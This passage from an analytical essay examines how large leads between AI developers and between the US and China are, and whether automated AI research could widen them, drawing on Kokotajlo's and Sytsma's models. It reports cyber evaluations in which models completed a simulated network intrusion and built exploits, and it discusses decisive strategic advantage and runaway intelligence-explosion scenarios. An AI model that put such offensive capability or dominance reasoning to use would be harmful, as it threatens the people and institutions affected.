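All of these lags are between four and eight months, but they show no clear trend. AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, while Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because of export controls, China's less mature chips and the American crackdown on distillation.

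Even for a single model, the measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on hacking and about six months behind on CAISI's general tests. On an index from the ranking company Artificial Analysis, it matched an OpenAI model that was 3.4 months older (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

### A simulated network attack

One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", shows more clearly what a lead can mean in practice. It imitates a company with about 20 computers. The AI starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

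In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out in mid-July and finished in one of its ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the test is whether a model can finish at all, Anthropic had a capability monopoly for a few weeks, and American companies had one for about three months.

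The lead lasted longer when measured by reliability. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The two most successful finished six and seven times out of ten. A separate test used 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The best models turned about 20 of them into the most serious type of attack, which lets the attacker run any program, while Kimi K3 turned none of them into such an attack.

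The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attack on it is easier to complete than one on a well-protected company.

### A crowded frontier with different strengths

Ordinary users also compare AI models on the website LM Arena, where they see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analysed the ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026.

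The top of the rankings became much more crowded between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth-ranked model by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, so the crowding was not only because the leading companies were releasing more models.

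Developers also caught up most in the areas where they were weakest. For every 10 points a developer was behind the best rival in a category such as mathematics or creative writing, its next model gained an average of 4.8 extra points there. Raman and colleagues tested for noise, since an unusually bad score is likely to be followed by a better one, and concluded that noise alone didn't explain the pattern.

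However, the developers' models still had different strengths. Raman and colleagues looked at 104 combinations of developer and category, allowing for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. In 29 of them, the developer was either stronger than expected in every quarter or weaker than expected in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models tended to be better at creative writing and long conversations than at coding and mathematics, relative to what was expected. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had a different pattern. These differences grew at first and later shrank, so they may not be permanent.

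Usage has also spread across more developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Raman and colleagues calculated the "effective number" of developers on it, which gives more weight to those with a larger share of the traffic. This number was 2.7 times as high in August 2026 as in January 2025. The increase is weak evidence about the whole market, because OpenRouter handles only a small part of all AI use and its customers can switch models unusually easily.

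Votes may also exaggerate how close the leading models are. If several models answer everyday questions well, voters can hardly tell them apart, even if one is much better at a week-long programming project. Both findings are evidence against a single company being best at everything, but they are weaker evidence about whether one company leads in a decisive ability, such as AI research.

### What lag should a shortage of compute cause?

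A simple formula gives the lag one would expect if compute were the only difference between two developers. Suppose the follower has 1/R of the leader's compute. Both increase their compute by a factor of c each year, and both use the same methods, which become e times more efficient each year. The follower's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by its efficiency, then grows by a factor of c × e a year. It has to grow by a factor of R to reach the leader's current level, so

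lag in years = ln R / ln(c × e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the follower has a tenth of the compute (R = 10), compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the lag is ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. A tenfold disadvantage in compute is therefore less than a year's disadvantage in time.

The value of e is uncertain. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated that the compute needed to match an early image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, which makes e about 1.7. The eight-month halving time for language models makes it about 2.8. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that it was around 4. With c still at 5, the formula gives these lags in months:

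| Leader's compute advantage (R) | e = 1.7 | e = 2.8 | e = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 times | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 12.9 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| 16 times | 15.5 | 12.6 | 11.1 |

On Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, OpenAI used about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, 1.7 times as much as Meta and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. With e at 2.8, the formula predicts lags of 1.8 months for Anthropic, 2.4 for Meta and 4.7 for SpaceXAI. Their lags on the ECI in spring 2026 were 1.5, 4 and 8 months. The formula gets the order right but underestimates how far Meta and SpaceXAI were behind, perhaps because they used their compute less well. The close match for Anthropic could be luck, since there are only three companies and the compute figures are rough.

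For China, the formula errs in the other direction and overestimates the lag. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 times and the Chinese lag at six and a half months. The formula predicts a lag of about a year for that advantage. It would predict a lag of six and a half months for a follower with about a quarter of the leader's compute.

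The newsletter ChinaTalk explains this by comparing Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. Its article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans. The advantages of following include distillation, copying methods that have already worked, and buying similar training data more cheaply. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation alone closes about half of a 13-month gap.

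Part of the discrepancy may arise because the sixteenfold figure compares countries rather than developers. American compute is divided among several rival developers and millions of customers, so the leading American developer probably has less than sixteen times the compute of the leading Chinese one. If it had closer to four times as much, the formula would fit without appealing to distillation.

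The formula assumes that the leader and follower use the same methods, so it underestimates the lag for a follower that learns about them late. If a new method takes d years to reach the follower, R must be multiplied by e^d. A six-month delay would lengthen the lag in the tenfold example from 10.5 months to about 13. The formula also assumes equal growth. If the leader grew faster and its advantage rose from 10 to 20 times, the lag would grow by about three months.

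### How measured gaps can mislead

Developers don't always release their best models, and evaluators often can't test the ones they hold back. Epoch AI's table lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but gives it no score. On two of CAISI's tests, one on software and one on hacking, Mythos Preview did much better than Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model with a score before Fable 5. OpenAI's unbroken lead on the index in early 2026 might have ended in April if Epoch AI had been able to score Mythos Preview. A company that used its best model only for its own research could have a lead that public rankings don't show, and that kind of lead would matter most in a race to AGI.

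Some benchmarks have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. On a set of advanced school mathematics problems given by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On a test where models had to rewrite programs in another language, they scored 42 and 80 percent. An average that includes many easy tests makes the trailing model look closer to the leader than it is.

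Developers can also train their models to do well on well-known tests, and distillation may raise test scores more than broader ability. V4 Pro was about two months behind the American leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on those CAISI chose. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, which gives it a motive to choose unfavourable tests, but it fixed its list in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one benchmark to check that it was running the model properly.

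*How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because people who want to keep their test questions secret often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

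Percentages are particularly misleading because a small gap can make the race look almost level without showing how long it would take to close or what the better model can do. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. By October the gap was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily.

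Stanford University reported that in March 2026 the best American model had an LM Arena rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model had 1,464, a gap of 2.7 percent. That percentage depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1,000 points to every model's Elo rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing how often any model beats another. The 39-point difference is more informative, because it means that voters would prefer the American model to the Chinese one about 56 percent of the time.

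A short lag in months can hide a large difference in ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, but on CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The difference in ability also depends on how fast the field is moving. In Epoch AI's data for early 2026, the best open-weight models were 8 points behind the best closed ones, or a little over six months of progress at 15 points a year. If progress doubled to 30 points a year and the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would fall to about three months, although the followers would be no closer in ability. If the lag stayed at six months instead, the gap would grow to 15 points, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro a year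 later.

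## When a lead grows and when it shrinks

Two models help explain when faster AI progress would widen a lead and when it would narrow it. Kokotajlo's is about who has access to which ideas. Sytsma's adds hardware, income and the use of AI throughout an economy.

The same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles every D months and the leader is T months ahead, the leader's system is 2^(T/D) times as capable as the follower's. With a three-month lead and capability doubling every year, that is 2^(3/12), or 1.19 times. If progress becomes ten times faster, capability doubles every 1.2 months, and the same three-month lead makes the leader's system 5.7 times as capable.

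| Clock-time lead | Capability lead, doubling every year | Capability lead, ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 1.02 times | 1.19 times |
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.19 times | 5.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 32 times |

A follower can therefore shorten its lag and still fall further behind in capability. If its lag falls from three months to one while progress becomes ten times faster, the leader goes from 1.19 times as capable as the follower to 1.8 times. The lag has to fall to nine days to keep the capability lead the same.

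### Hoarding ideas

In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even then there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He started from military history. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough for such a conquest. He thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology.

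In Kokotajlo's model, a project can pull ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, although Christiano's argument from size seems to suggest otherwise. Each project either publishes or hoards the ideas it discovers, and every project can use whatever is public. A project that hoards its ideas can therefore use its own secrets as well as everything the others publish.

Suppose the leader discovers 10 ideas a month and its closest rival discovers 8, and both keep them secret. Everyone else publishes 90. The leader then gains 100 new ideas a month and the rival gains 98, so the lead grows by two ideas every month, even though the leader makes only about a tenth of the world's discoveries. If ideas also help projects discover more, the lead grows faster.

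Kokotajlo wrote that secrets can get out through leaks, spies, and products that rivals can copy. He expected leaks and successful spying to increase only slightly, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. He also thought a leading project could run on investors' money for about five years without selling its innovations. At the time, DeepMind was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. Frontier developers now spend far more and depend on customers for much of the money, so it has become harder for them to afford keeping innovations off the market.

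During the Industrial Revolution, England passed laws to stop its new machinery from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs got the blueprints out. Kokotajlo thought a single company would leak less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for a much shorter time.

He imagined that the leading companies would "go quiet" as progress sped up, and that the first would be a year ahead of the second. Leaks and sales might cut this lead to six months, but he estimated that six months would by then bring as much progress as 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own multiplier gives only 5 to 50 years.

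### The mistake

A few months later, Kokotajlo realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time, an error none of his critics seemed to have noticed (*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*).

Suppose every project shares nothing and makes progress in proportion to the ideas it has. If the leader starts with 120 ideas, the follower starts with 100, and both totals double every year, then after two years the leader has 480 and the follower has 400. The gap has grown from 20 ideas to 80, but the follower is still a little over three months behind.

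Public ideas change this result. In the earlier example, suppose the leader starts 300 ideas ahead. The rival gains 98 ideas a month, so it is about three months behind. Now suppose everyone makes discoveries ten times faster. The rival gains 980 ideas a month, so the same 300 ideas put it only nine days behind. The leader's hoard also grows faster, gaining 20 ideas a month on the rival's. After a year the leader is 540 ideas ahead, but the rival gains that many in 17 days. At this rate, the leader would need more than eleven years to restore a three-month lead.

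Kokotajlo added a strong wind to his comparison with two accelerating cars, to stand for published ideas that push both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from the wind, the distance between the cars grows only slightly, while the time between them shrinks greatly. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

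He still thought that a short lead could be decisive in a fast-moving world, and that leads of the necessary length were fairly common. But he gave up the argument that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years. He also thought that if one company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. In the example above, the leader's share was about 10 percent.

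One commenter asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo said that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky" on this point. If power depends on the number of secrets, the leader in the example became stronger when its hoard grew from 300 to 540. But if power depends on how much better the leader's technology is overall, the leader keeps its advantage only if its hoard grows in proportion to everything the rival knows.

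### Do leaks speed up too?

Another commenter replied that research might speed up much more than leaks and spying, which depend on people and institutions. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

A small extension of his model gives a rough estimate of the lead. Suppose a fraction p of the leader's new ideas are its own secrets, each secret lasts L months, and the rival has no secrets. The leader then holds the secrets it discovered in the last L months. If both projects otherwise gain ideas at about the same rate, the leader's clock-time lead is roughly p × L months.

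If p is 10 percent and secrets last six months, the lead is 0.6 months, or 18 days. The length of the lead doesn't depend on how fast research moves, because when everyone works ten times faster, the leader has ten times as many secrets but the rival needs only a tenth of the time to learn each one. An 18-day lead makes the leader 1.04 times as capable as the rival at the old speed and 1.4 times as capable at the new one. If secrets also leak ten times faster, the lead drops to about two days and the leader is again 1.04 times as capable.

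If the same project discovered 30 percent of its ideas in-house, it would be 1.8 months ahead. That would make it 1.1 times as capable at the old speed and 2.8 times as capable at the new speed.

The commenter's point is plausible for leaks through people. An employee still has to resign and start another job, and a spy has to win someone's trust. It is less plausible for independent discovery, because rivals would also have AI to help with their research. AI could make hacking easier or harder, since it can help both attackers and defenders.

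*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar combination of forces. Its follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. That spread stops if the follower overtakes, because it then has nobody ahead to learn from. Diffusion can therefore bring the follower level with the leader, but the follower needs its own research to go further.

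### A model of two economies

Kokotajlo's model leaves out the profits and computing power that a lead might bring. Sytsma's model, which RAND published in February 2026, includes both. It has a leading bloc and a following bloc, and assumes that AGI can replace human labour in any job.

The model compares the blocs in technology (x), deployment (z), hardware (h) and income (y). Deployment means how far an economy puts AI to productive use. The symbol Δ is the gap between leader and follower in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, and a gap of 0.25 means the leader is 28 percent ahead. At a gap of 1 the leader has 2.7 times the follower's level, and at 4.6 it has 100 times.

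Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, or zero if that is negative)

change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
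| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A negative λ means a gap shrinks by itself, for instance because the follower copies the leader. If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, half of it disappears in about five years. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader pull further ahead in AI.

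The income gap, Δy, depends on the other gaps and on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. If investment responds quickly, Δy is Δx + Δz. When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot use all the AI it wants, so Δh replaces Δz. If investment responds slowly, income takes longer to reflect the leader's advantages.

In Kokotajlo's case where everyone hoards ideas, λx is zero because the leader always has 1.2 times as many ideas as the follower. Public ideas make λx negative. For λx to be positive, better AI must raise the leader's growth rate by more than diffusion raises the follower's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a related condition for progress that accelerates by itself. With the same research labour, a 1 percent larger stock of ideas must lead to more than 1 percent more discoveries. The paper cites historical estimates that AI software does not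 meet this condition without additional feedback.

### Three ways for the gap to grow

Once the temporary head starts have faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero, and the other terms determine whether the blocs converge. Sytsma identifies three ways they can diverge.

The simplest case is a positive λx, which makes the technology gap grow even if the leader learns nothing from deployment. The gap doubles every seven years at a λx of 0.1 and every seventeen months at 0.5. Sytsma calls this an intelligence-explosion dynamic, although growth at the low end of the range is much slower than the phrase suggests.

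The second is a deployment flywheel, in which using AI improves the technology and better technology leads to more use. Suppose hardware is plentiful, so the shortage term is zero. For a given technology gap, the deployment gap settles where the push from better technology balances its natural decay:

ρ Δx + λz Δz = 0, so Δz = ρ Δx / (−λz)

Putting this into the technology equation gives

change in Δx = (λx + βρ / (−λz)) × Δx

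The gap grows if the expression in brackets is positive. When λx and λz are both negative, that means

βρ > λx λz

The left side is the strength of the flywheel, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. The leader can pull away even though its technology keeps spreading to the follower.

The third route is reinvestment in hardware. When hardware is scarce, deployment can grow only as fast as the supply of chips and data centres, and the leader uses its extra income to buy more of them. With quick investment, the hardware gap settles where μ(Δx + Δh) + λh Δh = 0. The same substitution gives

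βμ > λx (λh + μ)

A shortage can therefore slow the leader down and still protect its lead, if the follower is too poor to buy as much hardware.

### Examples of convergence and divergence

Sytsma gives sample values for several possible futures. In a "scaling wall", gaps close quickly and the leader gains little from deployment. In a "stable gap", gaps close more slowly. In a "development flywheel", the leader gains a great deal from deployment.

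Suppose the leader starts with a gap of 0.25 in technology, deployment and hardware, so its income is 1.65 times the follower's. This is what a head start of 0.5 a year would produce in six months. If investment responds quickly and the head start then ends, the equations give these results:

| | Scaling wall | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
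| β | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| μ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| βμ | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| λx (λh + μ) | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Income ratio after 10 years | 1.06 | 1.55 | 22 |
| Income ratio after 20 years | 1.01 | 1.43 | 1.8 million |

Hardware is scarce in all three cases, so the reinvestment condition determines the outcome. In the flywheel case, the technology gap initially grows by 0.175 a year (−0.2 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25). The hardware gap stays constant at first, because new investment of 0.1 × 0.5 balances decay of 0.2 × 0.25. But the growing technology gap soon raises the leader's income, which pays for more hardware. The leader becomes 100 times as rich as the follower after about twelve and a half years.

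In the stable gap, the technology gap grows by 0.0125 a year at first, while the hardware gap shrinks by the same amount. As the leader loses its hardware advantage, it learns less from deployment, and the technology gap begins to close. It closes very slowly, and after 20 years the leader is still 43 percent richer.

In the stable-gap case, the gap closes slowly only because the model assumes that hardware is scarce. Its βρ (0.08) exceeds its λxλz (0.0225), so it meets the condition for a flywheel. With unlimited hardware and the same starting gaps, the leader would be about 1,500 times as rich as its rival after 20 years.

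An income ratio of 1.8 million between two economies is implausible. It arises because the equations are linear, so the feedback never weakens however far ahead the leader gets. Sytsma acknowledges that followers might catch up faster when the gap is wide, since they would have more to copy. The gap would then level off at a large but finite size.

### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the right values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random ones, covering four lengths of head start and both quick and slow investment. Sytsma recorded whether the blocs converged and whether the leader became at least 100 times as rich within 20 years. If two blocs start equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to open a gap that large.

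| Head start | Runs that converge, quick / slow investment | Hundredfold gap, quick investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly affects how many runs converge. This is because the model is designed so that the feedback terms alone determine whether a gap grows or shrinks, while the head start only sets the gap's initial size. The initial lead could matter much more if the real economy had a threshold, such as a lead large enough for the leader to buy most of the world's chips.

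Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx. Hardware reinvestment produced 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel produced two. Flywheels were rare mainly because they tended to run short of hardware. Sytsma's summary gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with a positive λx and about 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

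Most of the remaining runs that diverged did so very slowly. Sytsma classifies a run as a decisive economic advantage if its gap tends to grow, however small the gap is, so the category includes runs that are hard to describe as dominance. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years, a growth difference of about 1.3 percentage points a year.

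### Could a follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower tried to hold the leader back once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows both its research and its deployment. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. The results show how often the strongest version of each policy prevented a hundredfold gap:

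| Policy | Runs with a positive λx | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

When λx was positive, denial that failed to prevent the hundredfold gap delayed it by only 1.3 years on average. Denial worked better when the follower acted earlier, and strong early denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of these cases. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength.

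The poor result for denial depends partly on how Sytsma defined a strong policy. Such a policy lowers λx by 0.06, while the simulations allow λx to be as high as 0.50. A λx of 0.30 would therefore fall only to 0.24, and the technology gap would keep growing by itself. A policy that cut off the leader's supply of new chips might have a much larger effect.

It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such restrictions. The model has only two blocs, so it leaves out countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, on which chipmaking depends. A coalition of smaller countries could make the restrictions easier to impose, or the leader could win those countries over first.

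### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma presents the simulations as a map of what could happen under deep uncertainty and does not treat the shares as forecasts. The figure of 39 to 62 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that one bloc comes to dominate, and it depends heavily on the range chosen for λx.

The simulations draw λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50. Positive values make up 0.50 of that 0.80 range, so technology is self-reinforcing by assumption in 62.5 percent of draws. All of those runs diverge. When λx is positive and λz is negative, the right side of the flywheel condition is negative and βρ cannot be, so the condition always holds. The hardware condition gives the same result within Sytsma's ranges.

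About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should therefore have had a positive λx, which allows a rough breakdown:

| Outcome after 20 years | Negative λx (about 1,500 runs) | Positive λx (about 2,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Converging | 56% | 0% |
| Diverging, below a hundredfold gap | 38% | 22% |
| Hundredfold gap | 5% | 78% |

Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.50 on work by Eth and Davidson, who estimated that recent AI software progress has a doubling time of about six months and that automating AI research could make it three to six times faster. Sytsma assumes that the speed-up is fourfold, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after diffusion. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.5 a year, where 1.4 is the yearly growth of software in natural-log units.

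This calculation measures how fast the leader would pull away at a steady pace. In the model, however, λx is multiplied by the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster as it gets further ahead. The two rates are equal only when the gap is 1, which is when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. At a gap of 4, the leader pulls away four times as fast in the model as the estimate supports. This mismatch weakens the case for treating runaway growth as the typical result. A very large lead remains possible, because if the gap kept growing by 0.5 a year, the leader's technology would be a hundred times as good in about nine years.

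A bigger problem is that the estimate applies only if the leader has automated AI research and the follower hasn't. The model holds λx constant for 20 years, but the measured lag between American and Chinese models in 2026 was four to eight months. A follower that also automated its research within a year would get a similar boost, leaving much less reason for λx to stay positive. In the forum post *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, Whitfill also doubts that self-improving AI would necessarily keep today's leaders ahead.

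The ranges for β and ρ have even less evidence behind them. Sytsma says that nothing in the past shows how strong these effects would be, and lets both vary from 0 to 1. βρ therefore averages 0.25, while λxλz is at most 0.108 when λx is negative. As a result, the simulations easily meet the flywheel condition whenever hardware is plentiful. Narrower ranges would produce more convergence.

Readers who disagree with Sytsma's range for λx can make a rough adjustment. If q is the probability that λx is positive, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap is about 0.78q + 0.05(1 − q). Sytsma's range implies a q of 62.5 percent, which gives a share of about 51 percent. A q of 10 percent would give about 13 percent, before correcting for the other assumptions.

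## Whether AI that does AI research would widen the gap

In Sytsma's simulations, nearly all of the largest leads arose when better AI helped its owner improve AI further. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines how that could happen. A developer trains a model that can do AI research, and the model finds methods that reach the same capability with less compute. The developer can then run more copies of the model, or faster ones, on the chips it already has. The developer also uses the new methods to train a better model, so the next round starts with more and better AI researchers.

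Tom Davidson suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the number of top people behind today's biggest AI innovations may be only in the "double digits", whereas a company could run thousands or millions of AI researchers. But a million copies would not do a million times as much useful work as one, because many would try similar ideas.

### When the loop speeds up

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The loop speeds up only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to outpace this rising difficulty. Eth and Davidson express the balance as r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

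Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the first doubling of total research takes six months. The second doubling requires twice as much research as the first. If r is 1.2, the AI workforce is by then 2.3 (2^1.2) times as productive, so the second doubling takes 6 × 2/2.3 = 5.2 months. If r is 0.8, the workforce is only 1.7 times as productive, so the second doubling takes 6.9 months.

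| Doubling of total research | Months taken (r = 1.2) | Efficiency reached (r = 1.2) | Months taken (r = 0.8) | Efficiency reached (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 2.3 times | 6.0 | 1.7 times |
| Second | 5.2 | 5.3 times | 6.9 | 3.0 times |
| Third | 4.5 | 12 times | 7.9 | 5.3 times |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 28 times | 9.1 | 9.2 times |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 64 times | 10.4 | 16 times |

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the rounds would shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than four years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point as methods approached the best the hardware allows.

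Nobody can measure r precisely enough to tell 1.2 from 0.8. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. They rely heavily on work by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared progress in several kinds of software with the research effort behind it. For the chess program Stockfish, r was about 0.8. Using a model whose inputs are partly guesses, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

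Even with r below 1, automation could cause a burst of progress. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation in which r is 0.7 and the first year after full automation brings 3.5 years of progress without any new chips. The burst occurs because the research workforce grows suddenly when AI takes over the research, and it fades later. In a close race, it could matter a great deal if the leader had time to use it before the follower had a burst of its own.

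### Do extra researchers need extra chips?

The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. If a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, a million more researchers may add little. Training a new model from scratch also takes months, however clever its designers are.

Economists describe this kind of disagreement with a formula for how two inputs combine:

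research output = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. Both start at 1, and the equal weights of ½ keep the example simple. The dispute is about ρ, which determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, output cannot rise above a certain ceiling without more compute.

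| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour and the same compute | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 266 times | none |

In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from a decade of data on only four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted all research compute equally, they got 2.58, which would make chips a minor obstacle. They then assumed that useful experiments must be about as large as the best current models, and counted how many of those each company could run. This estimate was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

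Davidson thinks they often are. AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, stop the bad ones early and look for methods they can test cheaply. More efficient algorithms would also make each experiment and training run cheaper and faster. He adds that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even though frontier experiments have become vastly more expensive. But research budgets grew enormously over the same period, and some methods that work in small models fail in large ones.

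People can be a bottleneck too. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If AI does 90 percent of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the job can go at most ten times faster. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts many such losses, including agents repeating one another's work, and progress that is closer to a straight line than to an explosion.

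### How much research AI does now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its automation index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI does nothing, to 5, where it works alone. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4, it does most of a task from a general instruction and a person checks the result. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at level 4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

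These are Anthropic's own measurements. An agent based on Claude, Anthropic's own AI, classified 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If the tasks at level 4 used to take 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI's help with other tasks.

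OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. This was the company's own assessment. It hopes to have an AI researcher capable of advancing the field by March 2028.

Open-ended research seems harder. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but they suggest that writing the code is no longer the hardest part.

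### How much faster progress has become

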